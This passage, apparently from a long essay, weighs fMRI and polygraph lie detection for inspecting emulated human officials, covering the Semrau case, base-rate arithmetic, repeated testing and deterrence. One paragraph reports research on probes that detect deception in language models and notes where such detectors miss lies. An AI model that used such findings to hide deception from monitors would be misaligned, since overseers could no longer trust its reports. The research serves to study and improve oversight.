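where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With *k* equal to 1, this removes exactly the part of *b* that points in the same direction as *c*. The researchers adjusted *k* until the decoder predicted selfishness no better than chance in people it had not been trained on.

The corrected decoder scored 56.0 percent on single messages, so its accuracy at detecting lies had barely fallen. It could now also distinguish lies from selfish messages, though with only 53.3 percent accuracy. fMRI therefore seems to pick up something about lying that selfishness doesn't explain, but the signal is very faint. Lee and colleagues add that the signal need not be unique to lying, since it may partly reflect judging whether a message is true, which only the deception game required.

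An official who defends a legal pay rise for ministers is being selfish but may be honest, and the uncorrected decoder would tend to flag her as deceptive. Fear, embarrassment and loyalty to a colleague would each need its own control experiment, which would be easy to run on copies of an emulation. Recording every neuron might also raise the 53.3 percent a great deal, but the fMRI experiment cannot show how much of the weakness comes from blurred scans and how much from lying and selfishness being similar brain states.

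### The Semrau case

American courts have had to decide whether fMRI lie detection was ready for use on a real defendant. Lorne Semrau was a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care to nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of charging public health insurance for a more expensive service than his doctors had recorded, and he replied that he had billed in good faith. To support this, he had Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold fMRI lie detection, scan his brain free of charge. Judge Stranch (2012) described the tests for the federal appeals court in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*.

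In the scanner, Semrau saw questions such as "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?", each with an instruction to lie or to tell the truth. Neutral questions such as "Is today Tuesday?" served as a baseline. Laken ran two scans in December 2009, on different charges, and judged Semrau "not deceptive" in the first and deceptive in the second. He blamed the second result on fatigue, repeated that scan two weeks later with shorter questions, and concluded that Semrau was not deceptive.

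Laken testified that laboratory studies had found accuracy between 86 and 97 percent, but conceded in cross-examination that his 2009 study of a mock sabotage had found only 71 percent. He also described "a huge false positive problem". The method classified truthful people as lying 60 to 70 percent of the time, and in one study it correctly classified only 6 percent of them. He used this to explain Semrau's failed scan. Stranch found the explanation troubling because it could justify retesting anybody until they passed.

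The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the scans. Nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory. Semrau was 63, while Laken's subjects had been between 18 and 50, and none of the studies had included a repeat scan after an unwelcome result. The prosecution had not known about the tests, so it could not propose questions. Laken also accepted that his finding applied to the answers as a whole, and that Semrau could have lied on some of them. The jury convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud and acquitted him on nearly all the rest, a verdict that Stranch considered fully consistent with a general finding of truthfulness.

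Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) said the ruling was correct given what was known at the time. A month earlier, according to *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a Maryland judge had refused to admit similar evidence offered by the defendant in a murder trial. Neither court permanently ruled out the method. Shen reports that the magistrate judge in Semrau's case thought better-tested fMRI evidence might one day be admissible, even if nobody could measure its error rate in real cases.

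Emulation would remove some of the weaknesses that undermined Semrau's evidence. Fatigue would not matter, since the inspector could start every test from the same rested state. Laken acknowledged that his scans could show only what Semrau believed on the day of the scan, not what he had been thinking when he sent the bills years earlier. With an emulated official, inspectors could examine states from the time of the conduct, if they had archived them. But repeated testing would be a worse problem, because a friendly examiner could run a thousand sessions overnight and report only the best one. The rules would have to fix in advance how many runs count and how to combine them.

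### What the public would want to know

An official who has taken a bribe may make a false statement about it, and may also be hiding knowledge of the details. An official who has done nothing wrong so far may already intend to abuse power. Others have neither done nor planned anything wrong, but have a disposition to abuse power that will show only when they have enough of it. Most experiments so far concern false statements.

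Detecting hidden knowledge doesn't require a lie. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* treats it as a separate use of fMRI. An interrogator shows a suspect a picture of the crime scene and looks for signs of familiarity. Shen describes an experiment by Jesse Rissman, Anthony Wagner and colleagues, who showed people a set of faces and then scanned them as they looked at the same faces mixed with new ones. The scans revealed with great accuracy whether a person thought she had seen a face before, even when the decoder had been trained only on other people. They were much less informative about whether she had actually seen it. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* notes that imaging studies of lies about concealed information failed to replicate one another fully, even when their procedures were similar.

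Recognition may be easier to detect than lying, but it is less direct evidence of guilt. An emulation's log would show whether the official had actually seen a document, something the scans missed, and the decoder would show whether it remembered seeing it, but neither would show what the official had done about it.

The evidence on intentions comes from much simpler tasks. In a 2007 experiment, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues let people decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers, and scanned their brains before the numbers appeared. The decoder identified the choice with up to 71 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. The participants had formed these intentions freely and had not yet acted on them, but the researchers had supplied both options and knew when each person would choose. An official's plan to ignore an election result might take shape over months and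 depend on how close the vote was.

Dispositions are even harder to detect, because a person may be wrong about her own. A candidate who sincerely says that she would never use the police against her opponents is not lying, even if five years in power would change her, so a perfect lie detector would pass her. The National Research Council encountered a version of this problem in job applicant screening, where examiners ask about past conduct, such as drug use, to predict a different kind of conduct, such as leaking secrets. It found no explicit statement of a plausible theory connecting the two, let alone evidence for one.

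The closest brain-imaging result comes from Nobuhito Abe and Joshua Greene, who reported in 2014 that people whose reward system responded more strongly to the prospect of money were more likely to cheat in a separate game. This is a correlation across a group of people in a laboratory, and it falls far short of predicting what one person would do with command of an army. Staged situations test dispositions more directly, but only by observing conduct.

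### Where known lies would come from

Researchers usually get the known lies they need to train a decoder by telling subjects when to lie, but an instructed lie differs from one a person chooses to tell. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* points out that instructed subjects never have to choose between telling the truth and gaining something by lying, and face no high stakes. In *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to come closer to real deception while recording electrical activity from the scalp, and found that lies changed the signals. But no laboratory can threaten volunteers with prison or the loss of a career.

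Stakes can affect the brain activity that a lie produces. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, subjects committed a mock theft and answered questions in an fMRI scanner. The researchers told them that a lie detector was on during some parts of the interrogation and off during others. In two regions on the left and right sides of the brain, activity rose during lies only when subjects thought the detector was on. A decoder trained on people who had nothing to lose by being caught may therefore do worse on an official who could lose office.

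Real-life lies have the opposite problem. The stakes are real, but usually only the speaker knows whether she lied. Laken described this to the court as the question of "what is the real world baseline truth". Researchers can use confessions to establish the truth, but whether a suspect confesses often depends on the test result. After a bad result, the examiner presses the suspect harder and may get a confession, which then seems to prove the test right, but a liar who passes goes home and never confesses. For this reason, the National Research Council judged that field studies of the polygraph tend to overstate its accuracy.

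Copies of an emulation could supply lies that are both freely chosen and known to be lies. With the consent of a volunteer emulation, researchers could stage an offer of money to only some of its copies, and some of those would accept. An inspector would then question every copy about the money, and each would believe that its position depended on the answer. The log would show which copies took the money, so the researchers could identify the lies without a confession. The honest copies would be the same person as the liars with a slightly different recent past, which is a closer comparison than any experiment on living people can offer.

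The researchers could then create innocent copies that are likely to look guilty. They might wrongly accuse some, give some an unrelated secret to be ashamed of, and offer others a legal way to enrich themselves. A decoder that still separated the liars from all of these would have passed a much harder test than the one that the uncorrected decoder of Lee and colleagues failed. Nobody can yet run such an experiment, and it would have gaps even if they could. The log proves that a copy took the money, but not that it remembers doing so, and a false answer from a faulty memory is not a lie. Copies that suspect they are in a simulation may also lie more calmly than an official in real danger.

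An honest volunteer would supply few lies, because few of its copies would take the money. The researchers would have to train the decoder on more corruptible people and then apply it to officials whose brains may work differently. Lee and colleagues say that differences between individuals need further work even in the laboratory. To study dispositions, the researchers would have to let copies govern simulated offices for subjective years, then see whether the copies that eventually abused power had anything in common at the start.

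Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are the closest case in which researchers have complete access to a system that can produce lies. A participant in the online debate about mind-reading technology thinks that good methods for understanding these networks would probably transfer to human brains with moderate adjustment, though nobody has shown this. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained simple decoders on the internal activity of one of Meta's Llama models, using instructed lies and role-play, then tested them on other kinds of deception, such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the best decoder caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones, but the researchers considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

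Later work in the same year supported that caution. Kretschmar and colleagues collected over 70,000 lies and honest answers from four models in *Liars' Bench* (2025), and found that existing detectors systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. An inspector would most need a detector for those lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough by themselves. An emulated person might be easier to label than a chatbot, because we have long experience of judging what people believe when they speak, while a model's false statement may be a mistake or part of a role.

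## How many honest officials would fail and how many abusers would pass

An imperfect decoder will fail some honest officials and pass some abusers. How many depends on the decoder's accuracy, the threshold inspectors set for failing, and how common abuse is among the officials they test. The closest evidence comes from polygraph screening, which also looks for undiscovered misconduct, and the same calculation of errors applies to both.

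### How accurate the polygraph is

The National Research Council rated polygraph tests on an accuracy index, the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 across seven studies of real criminal cases. Lee and colleagues' fMRI decoder would score about 0.57 on single messages, although a polygraph examiner repeats each question and so has more data to judge from.

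The studies behind these medians varied widely. Among tests that wrongly failed about 10 percent of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent. The Council found that the date, size, quality and funding of the studies explained little of this variation. A government that adopted one of these tests could not tell from the published results where in that range its test would fall.

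The Council also thought the figures too high for ordinary use, even when the examiner asks about one specific incident. Laboratory subjects have just committed a clear-cut mock crime and face a well-trained examiner. In real cases the examiner often knows the evidence, which can influence how he conducts the test. Medical tests also seldom do as well in general use as in their first trials. The Council could not say how large the overestimate was.

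Emulation could reduce the examiner's influence, since software takes its readings the same way every time, but the decoder would still be trained on volunteers and used on officials. The Council also mentions evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others believe them guilty. An honest minister in a press scandal would be in that position, so wrongful failures might be most common when the public most wants an inspection.

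Researchers still disagree about the comparison question test, which compares a person's responses to an accusation with their responses to another troubling question. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, combined 138 sets of results and found the equivalent of an accuracy index of 0.91. They consider this conservative because they included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as substandard. Accuracy was higher in real cases than in experiments, and it rose with the stakes for the person tested. This is evidence against the view that laboratory results are a poor guide to how the test performs on real suspects.

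Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) had reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*. They found that the quality of the research had changed little since the Council's report and that the test's error rate was still unknown. They also accused the test's defenders of misrepresenting the Council's analysis as support for claims of 90 percent accuracy.

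Much of this disagreement is about whether researchers studying real cases know who was lying. Honts and colleagues accept that nearly all such studies rely on confessions, which may depend on the test result. They point to two that used paired tests instead and found similar accuracy, though critics dispute that method too. The choice between the two camps matters less for inspection, however, because even in the defenders' own pooled figures, the test catches 87.9 percent of liars and wrongly fails 15.7 percent of truthful people. The defenders call these figures suspect because the studies drew the line between passing and failing in different places, but the Council also assumed a false-positive rate of about 16 percent in its most optimistic example of screening. The defenders also left out broad pre-employment screening, the kind of test most like inspecting a candidate for office.

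Accuracy in screening is even less certain. *The Polygraph* is a debate recorded by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. In it, the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin, who led the introduction of compulsory polygraph tests for sex offenders in Britain, estimated screening accuracy at closer to 80 than 90 percent. He agreed that the research to prove this estimate was missing, and the psychologist Aldert Vrij said there was no peer-reviewed evidence for it. *Lie Detection*, a review of the whole field, finds that physiological and brain-based methods do better than people who judge by demeanour, but still fall well below the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

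### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

To show what such accuracy means in practice, the Council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected of any polygraph in the field. Examiners still have to choose a threshold, the score above which a person fails.

Among 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, a "suspicious" threshold set to catch eight of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees, or 16 percent of the loyal staff. A "friendly" threshold fails only 39 loyal employees but passes eight of the spies. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more accurate test can reduce both. The friendly threshold classifies over 99.5 percent of the employees correctly, but passing all 10,000 untested would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

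Even at the suspicious threshold, an employee who fails is almost certainly loyal, because there are so few spies to find. The share of guilty people among all those tested is called the base rate, and here it is 0.1 percent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the share of guilty people among those who fail. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then

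guilty share of failures = *b* × *s* / [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

The proportion of all employees who are guilty and fail is *b* × *s*, and the proportion who are innocent and fail is (1 − *b*) × *f*. With *b* = 0.001, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.16, 0.5 percent of those who fail are guilty, or one spy for every 200 loyal employees.

The Council found that the base rate affects this ratio much more than the test's threshold or accuracy does. Its example was a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half the guilty. If police give this test to suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81 percent of those who fail are guilty. If a security agency gives it to staff, one in 1,000 of whom is guilty, 0.4 percent of those who fail are guilty. A test that works well on suspects may therefore be nearly useless for screening.

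American agencies seem to have set polygraph thresholds that few of their own staff would fail. The Department of Defense reported that 290 of 8,784 people tested, about 3 percent, reacted significantly or volunteered information. In 2002 the director of the FBI said that fewer than 1 percent of 700 employees had results that examiners could not resolve. By the Council's calculation, a programme that fails 1 percent of those tested would catch 30 percent of spies if its accuracy index were 0.90, and 13 percent if it were 0.80. The FBI had ordered its tests after discovering that its agent Robert Hanssen had spied for Moscow for years. At 13 percent, a spy like Hanssen who took three such tests would have a 66 percent chance of passing all of them, even if the results were independent and he did not try to beat the tests.

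A pass on a friendly test is therefore very weak evidence of honesty. In the Council's example, it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 0.1 percent to 0.08 percent. Yet the Council found that many counterintelligence officials believed anybody who passes is "cleared". The public might make the same mistake about an emulated official who had passed an inspection, and then pay less attention to audits and journalists.

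Examiners can also shift the threshold by how they treat unclear results. According to Honts and colleagues, an FBI supervisor testified in a 2016 criminal case that the bureau's policy was to let as few liars through as possible, with almost no concern for innocent people who failed, so its examiners treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts calculated from government data that only 17 percent of innocent people would avoid interrogation under this policy. Rules for inspecting officials would need to specify how to treat unclear readouts as well as where to set the threshold.

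### The same test on a thousand officials

Suppose inspectors used the Council's optimistic test, at its suspicious threshold, on 1,000 emulated officials. The table shows the expected results if one, 50 or 200 of them are abusing their office.

| Abusers among 1,000 officials | Abusers who fail | Abusers who pass | Honest officials who fail | Guilty share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.1%) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 160 | 0.5% |
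| 50 (5%) | 40 | 10 | 152 | 21% |
| 200 (20%) | 160 | 40 | 128 | 56% |

Abuse of office may well be more common than spying, which considerably strengthens the case for inspection. If 5 percent of officials are abusers, one in five of those who fail is an abuser. That is enough to justify investigating an official who fails, but not dismissing them. Passing lowers the chance that an official is an abuser from 5 percent to 1.2 percent.

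It is hard to establish how common abuse would be. The Council says that nobody ever knows the true base rate in screening and that one can only set rough limits on it. For major spying at the FBI, it pointed to one known case among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history, and it thought careless disclosure of secrets was probably far more common. Corruption convictions could set only a lower limit for human officials, because they miss everyone who was never caught. An emulation that need never leave office may also behave differently from a politician facing retirement. The rates of 5 and 20 percent are therefore illustrations rather than estimates.

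The base rate also depends on what counts as abuse. Among the first 2,000 people whom the US Department of Energy screened by polygraph, 85 reacted strongly enough to need further tests. The department cleared all of them after they admitted minor infractions, such as "pillow talk" about classified work. The Council points out that all 85 results were false positives if the purpose was to find serious breaches, but correct if any infraction counted. The department's examiners seemed to use the broad definition for people who failed and the narrow one for people who passed. Officials told the Council that almost everybody who has held a security clearance has committed some minor infraction, so a similar interrogation of the people who passed might have produced just as many admissions.

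Grubin's evidence that compulsory testing works has the same weakness. He told CREST that about two-thirds of the sex offenders judged deceptive later disclosed something that explained the result, and he took this to confirm that those results were not false positives. To know whether the test had singled out the right people, researchers would also have to question the offenders who passed, and just as hard.

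Inspectors of officials could likewise improve their apparent record by defining abuse broadly. If accepting a free concert ticket counts as abuse, the base rate might approach 100 percent and nearly every failure would be correct, but the government would be suspending ministers for trivial offences. If only a plan to cancel an election counts, the base rate might be as low as it is for spies. The scheme looks best for intermediate offences, such as taking bribes, that are serious enough to justify suspension and perhaps common enough that a tolerable share of failures would be correct.

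Even then, many honest officials would be out of office at any moment. If 5 percent of the 1,000 officials were abusers, the suspicious threshold would suspend 192 officials after one round, 152 of them honest. The reference version relies on an ordinary investigation to reinstate them, but it is hard for officials to prove that they have never taken a bribe. The CIA at one time had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. According to a commission that the Council cites, the officers were in effect suspended, some of them for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". Copies of suspended officials could not fill in for them, because the inspectors would have the same reason to suspect the copies.

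At a base rate of 5 percent, the friendly threshold looks better for officials than it does for spies. It would suspend about 14 officials, ten of them guilty, and let 40 abusers continue. A legislature might reasonably prefer this result to 152 wrongful suspensions, especially if it had other ways of catching abusers. The Council argues that the threshold should depend on how much harm each error does. Failing an honest applicant usually does less harm than failing an experienced employee, and passing a guilty person does more harm when the job gives access to greater secrets. For officials, this suggests stricter inspection before appointment than during a term, and the strictest for posts that control the police or the army.

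The table may also be too favourable. If the accuracy index were 0.80 instead of 0.90, a threshold that still caught 80 percent of abusers would fail 36 percent of honest officials. If 5 percent of officials are abusers, 344 of every 1,000 officials tested would fail wrongly instead of 152, and the share of failed officials who are abusers would fall from 21 to 10 percent.

A better decoder would improve the figures. By Bayes' theorem, half of the officials who fail would be abusers when *f* = *b* × *s* / (1 − *b*), where *f* is the false-positive rate, *b* is the base rate of abusers and *s* is the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the false-positive rate would have to be about 4 percent at a base rate of 5 percent, but 0.08 percent at a base rate of one in 1,000. Full access to an emulation's state makes the first target at least plausible. The second would require a decoder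 that wrongly failed fewer than one honest official in a thousand.

Inspections after an incident start from a higher base rate of abuse, because some evidence already points to the official. Inspectors can also ask specific questions. On the Council's figures, the reference version's inspections after incidents are much better justified than its routine ones.

Copying changes what a small error rate means, because one mistaken pass clears every copy of the same saved state. If 5 percent of officials are abusers, a thousand unrelated officials who pass would include about 12 abusers. A thousand copies of one official who passed would most likely include none, but there is a 1.2 percent chance that all of them would share a settled intention to abuse power.

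### Ten inspections of the same official

The reference version inspects officials repeatedly while they are in office, so an honest official has to pass every time. Suppose the errors are independent, so that the result of one inspection does not change the official's chances at the next. With a false-positive rate of 16 percent, an honest official's chance of passing ten inspections is 0.84^10, or about 17 percent, so about five out of six honest officials would fail at least once. To keep wrongful failures below 5 percent over ten inspections, the false-positive rate for each one would have to be about 0.5 percent.

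Fast emulations would need an even lower false-positive rate. If inspections are yearly in the time an emulation experiences, an emulation running a hundred times faster than a living person will face a hundred inspections in a calendar year. At a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, 39 percent of honest officials running at that speed would fail at least one inspection within that year. Keeping that figure to 5 percent would require a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, a tenth of the rate needed for ten inspections.

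Asking about several abuses in one session has a similar effect. Grubin told CREST that a truthful person is more likely to fail as the number of separate questions rises. If an inspector asks about ten abuses, such as bribery, election tampering and misuse of the police, and each has its own 16 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest official is as likely to pass that one session as to pass ten single-subject inspections.

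Independent errors would also help the inspector, though. Suppose he uses the friendly threshold, which catches 20 percent of abusers and fails 0.39 percent of honest officials, and repeats the inspection ten times. An official who abused power throughout would have an 89 percent chance of failing at least once, and an honest one less than a 4 percent chance. Both figures are better than those for a single inspection at the suspicious threshold. Repeated inspection is slow, since an abuser would last until the fifth inspection on average, but many lenient inspections might work where one strict inspection would not.

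All of this assumes that the errors are independent, and in an emulation they may not be. Some of the things that make a living person fail a polygraph vary from day to day, such as a bad night's sleep or an impatient examiner. An inspector can remove this variation by restoring an emulation to the same rested state before every session. If he also repeats the questions and the random numbers exactly, the decoder will give the same score every time, and a thousand tests will provide no more information than one.

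If the decoder flags an official because she dreads accusations, or because her brain handles memories of money in an unusual way, it will probably flag her again at next year's inspection. She will have learned and changed by then, but those traits will probably remain.

If every error repeated, 84 percent of honest officials would pass all ten inspections, compared with 17 percent if errors were independent. The other 16 percent would fail every inspection and be unable to hold office, and each failure would look like further evidence against them. An inspector who retested everyone who failed would reinstate most of the honest officials if errors were independent, but none of them if every error repeated.

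Abusers whom the decoder missed once would go on passing. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 officials are abusers, that the first inspection catches 40, and that honest people replace them. A second inspection at the suspicious threshold will wrongly fail about 158 honest officials. It will also catch eight of the ten remaining abusers if the decoder's errors are independent, but none if the errors repeat. Repeating the lenient inspection would not help either, because it would catch the same 20 percent of abusers every time.

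The true position probably lies between these extremes, and a government could easily misread it. The Council gives the example of examiners who follow increasingly precise instructions for scoring charts. Their scores will agree more often, but if the instructions are wrong, they will all make the same mistake. Examiners using their own imperfect methods might err in different directions and come close to the truth on average. A single official decoder would be an extreme case of precise instructions. Its results would agree perfectly with one another, which might impress a court, but that agreement would not make them more accurate.

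Inspectors could reduce repeated errors by using several decoders, trained by separate teams on different people and reading different parts of the brain. They would have to check how often the decoders were wrong about the same person, because decoders trained on the same few saved states of corrupt officials might share blind spots. The Council says that in any sequence of tests, such as a scan followed by a biopsy, the second test helps only if it adds independent information. It knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as the second test in screening. An investigation with documents and witnesses is independent of the decoder, which is a strong reason to keep it in the scheme despite the cost.

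Unlike polygraph examiners, inspectors could also question copies of the official, with her consent, about matters where the log already confirms her answers. If the decoder flagged these answers as lies, inspectors would know that it misreads her and could adjust her threshold or discard its verdict. This would protect the honest official who fails every time, although a decoder that reads her correctly on harmless subjects might still misread her when she faces an accusation that could end her career.

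Whatever the remedy, researchers would have to show that the false-positive rate was low enough. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 0.5 percent, they would have to test about 600 honest people without a false positive, and to be equally confident that it is below 0.05 percent, about 6,000. The Council's laboratory studies had a median of 48 subjects. Copies could quickly supply 6,000 subjects, but testing copies of one honest volunteer would show only that the decoder works on that volunteer.

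## Whether inspection would deter abuse

An inspection that misjudges many officials might still be worth having if the prospect of it kept them honest. The National Research Council distinguishes a polygraph test's validity, or how well it tells liars from truthful people, from its usefulness in preventing misconduct, drawing out admissions or reassuring the public. A test may be useful in these ways whether or not it is valid, but only if people believe that it will probably catch a liar and that failing it has serious consequences.

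In a procedure known as the "bogus pipeline", an interrogator connects someone to an inert machine that the person believes is a working polygraph. The Council knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when connected to a real polygraph than to a dummy. It had heard many anecdotes about confessions during polygraph tests, but found no direct scientific evidence of the test's usefulness and very little research on what makes a test deter people.

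Inspectors of emulations could try the same bluff with a decoder that does nothing. The Council expects evidence that a technique is invalid to undermine its usefulness in the long run, and emulated officials would be well placed to find such evidence, since some of them would set the inspectors' budget or review their error rates. Officials who trust a test too much may also relax other precautions, so the bluff would work safely only if they believed in the decoder when being tested but doubted it when making policy. The government would also have to keep the error rates secret, which would leave a wrongly suspended official with little basis for challenging the result.

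American agencies still use the polygraph although its weaknesses are publicly known. In 2002 a commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, recommended more polygraph screening at the FBI without taking a position on whether the test can detect deception. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, about 50 officers on the Pentagon's Joint Staff had to take polygraph tests after news stories about depleted weapons stockpiles. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, draws on 27 years at the CIA to argue that such tests are more theatre than fact. They may still deter leaks for a while, but only among officers who haven't read the criticism.

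### When abuse pays

Suppose a purely self-interested official faces one inspection. Abusing her office would bring her a gain *G*, and failing the inspection would cost her *L*. Her chance of failing is the sensitivity, *s*, if she is an abuser, and the false-positive rate, *f*, if she is honest. Abuse then has an expected value of *G* − *sL*, and honesty has an expected value of −*fL*, so abuse pays when

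*G* > (*s* − *f*)*L*

With the Council's optimistic figures of 80 percent for *s* and 16 percent for *f*, an official gains from abuse when it is worth more than 0.64*L* to her. She would be tempted by a bribe worth two-thirds of what she stands to lose, but not by one worth half. False positives weaken deterrence because honest officials can fail too. If *s* equals *f*, honest and corrupt officials fail equally often and the inspection deters nothing. If *s* is below *f*, abuse lowers her chance of failing.

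This calculation assumes that the official has no conscience, cares only about average results, and loses as much by failing an inspection wrongly as by failing it deservedly. It also assumes that nobody else could catch her. Many officials would refuse a bribe without any inspection, so the condition applies only to those who might take one.

In the reference version, an investigation follows every failed inspection, so innocent and guilty officials are treated differently. Suppose an innocent official who fails loses only a tenth of *L* before the investigators reinstate her. If they also prove every real abuse, the gain needed to make abuse worthwhile rises to 0.78*L*. If they prove only half, and the other abusers return to office after the same short suspension, the threshold falls to 0.42*L*. Even with a good decoder, deterrence would therefore depend heavily on the investigators' work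 with documents and witnesses.

Ordinary auditors also reduce what inspection can add. Let *a* be the chance that they catch an abuser without reading anybody's mind, and suppose that they never accuse an honest official. Without inspection, abuse pays when *G* exceeds *aL*. Inspection catches a share *s* of the abusers whom the auditors miss, but also fails some honest officials, so it raises the limit by

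[*s*(1 − *a*) − *f*]*L*

Suppose inspection catches 80 percent of abusers and wrongly fails 16 percent of honest officials. If auditors already catch half the abusers, inspection adds 0.24*L* to the deterrent. If they already catch 80 percent, it adds nothing, because it raises an abuser's chance of being caught by 16 percentage points, the same as an honest official's chance of failing. Inspection would add more if innocent officials were promptly reinstated. But an emulated official who works in a virtual office could leave a complete log of messages and payments, and auditors with that log might catch most bribery. Inspection would then deter mainly the abuses that look innocent from outside, such as a lawful order given for a corrupt reason.

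Repeating inspections does not always increase deterrence. The table gives the gain above which abuse is worthwhile for the official, assuming that she abuses power throughout, that she loses *L* if she fails even one inspection, and that each inspection's errors are independent of the others. It uses the Council's suspicious threshold (80 and 16 percent) and its friendly one (20 and 0.39 percent).

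| Inspections | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64*L* | 0.20*L* |
| 2 | 0.67*L* | 0.35*L* |
| 5 | 0.42*L* | 0.65*L* |
| 10 | 0.17*L* | 0.85*L* |

After ten inspections at the suspicious threshold, an honest official has most likely failed at least once, so staying honest does little to protect her position. At the friendly threshold, ten inspections will probably remove an abuser but leave an honest official in office. If each inspection repeats the same errors, however, ten deter no more than one, and the suspicious threshold remains the stronger deterrent.

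Deterrence depends on the values of *s* and *f* that officials believe. An official who thinks the decoder catches 95 percent of abusers and wrongly fails 1 percent of honest people will refuse any gain below 0.94*L*, however inaccurate the decoder is. An anxious official who expects to fail half the time even if honest will give in at 0.3*L*. Each wrongful suspension reported in the newspapers would raise the false-positive rate officials expect, weakening deterrence even if the decoder stayed the same. The Council suggests that a lenient test deters more if people are unsure where the threshold lies, and much less if they know that nobody fails.

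Officials' beliefs about their chance of being caught also change with experience. If the decoder tends to repeat its errors on the same person, an official who took a bribe and passed inspection has good evidence that it cannot read her, and the next inspection will worry her less. Deterrence would then be weakest among officials who have already abused power and got away with it.

The calculation may not apply to the largest abuses. An official who seized power permanently would control the inspectors afterwards and never incur *L*. Inspection could stop her only by detecting her intention beforehand, and intentions are among the hardest things to decode.

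### Polygraph tests for released offenders

Field evidence on compulsory, repeated testing comes from England and Wales, where released sex offenders must take polygraph tests as a condition of staying out of prison. The pilot began in April 2009 in eight probation areas in the Midlands. Gannon, Wood and colleagues compared 332 offenders in the pilot with 303 under ordinary supervision in seven areas of northern England in *An Evaluation of Mandatory Polygraph Testing for Sexual Offenders in the UK* (2014). Every three months they telephoned each offender's probation officer to ask what the offender had disclosed that affected his supervision, treatment or assessed risk.

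Among the tested offenders, 76.5 percent had made at least one such disclosure, against 51.2 percent in the comparison group. They averaged 2.60 disclosures each, against 1.25. The tested group had spent longer in the community, which might explain part of this difference, but it remained when the researchers controlled for that time. In an earlier pilot, which used volunteers and a poorly matched comparison group, tested offenders had 14 times the comparison group's odds of disclosing something, compared with about three times in the compulsory pilot.

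Nearly all the extra disclosures came in the test session. In ordinary supervision, the tested offenders disclosed about as much as the comparison group, with an average of 1.07 disclosures against 1.25. The test session added 1.49, and almost two-thirds of those came in the interview before the machine had measured anything, which fits the bogus pipeline. But the comparison group had no equivalent interview, so the figures cannot show how many disclosures a long, searching conversation would have produced without a machine. Gannon and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but think that testing would still have produced more.

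The rules make these admissions more surprising. Offenders could be sent back to prison for admitting that they had broken their release conditions, but not for failing the test alone. A purely self-interested offender would have said nothing and accepted closer supervision. Many may have expected the examiner to find out anyway, or chosen to admit something small. Probation officers rated the disclosures as no more serious, on the whole, than those in the comparison group.

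More disclosure helps supervisors, but it does not mean less offending. The evaluation measured offending only indirectly, through returns to prison. These were more common in the tested group, where 70 offenders were sent back, compared with 42 in the other group. Probation officers attributed 22 of the 70 returns to the polygraph. Without those, about 14 percent of each group would have been sent back, which suggests that testing exposed violations but did little to prevent them. However, closer supervision could have hidden a preventive effect, because officers who look harder find more violations.

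The share of offenders who failed fell between the first test and the second. Gannon and colleagues suggest that testing may have made them more compliant. They think it less likely that offenders had learned to beat the machine, because inconclusive and invalid results did not rise. But successful cheating would look like an ordinary pass, so this is only weak evidence against it. Offenders who had been sent back to prison were also missing from later rounds.

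Don Grubin tried to test deterrence more directly in 2004. His team told some offenders that they would take a polygraph test in three months, and told others only to expect a review of their behaviour. If the warning worked, the first group should have behaved better in the meantime. But 78 percent of offenders across both groups failed the test, and they admitted an average of 2.45 risky behaviours each, so the researchers abandoned the comparison and warned everybody of another test in six months. On that second test 71 percent passed, but only 21 of the original 50 offenders took it, and those who stayed may have been the ones with least to hide.

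A 2007 American study by McGrath and colleagues followed offenders for five years, comparing men who took polygraph tests with matched men who had similar treatment and supervision but no tests. The tested men admitted many risky acts, most previously unknown to their supervisors, yet the two groups did not differ meaningfully in sexual reoffending. Violent reoffending was lower among the tested men, at 2.9 percent against 11.5 percent. McGrath's team saw the polygraph as one more sanction that does not change behaviour. Gannon and colleagues reply that these men were most likely to reoffend non-sexually, so that is where a change might show. The tested men also took a test only once every 22 months on average, far less often than professional guidelines recommend. Later studies have still produced conflicting results on reoffending, according to the literature summary in *The use and operation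 of counter-terrorism polygraph examinations* (Keeton, Gerasimov and Pearce, 2023).

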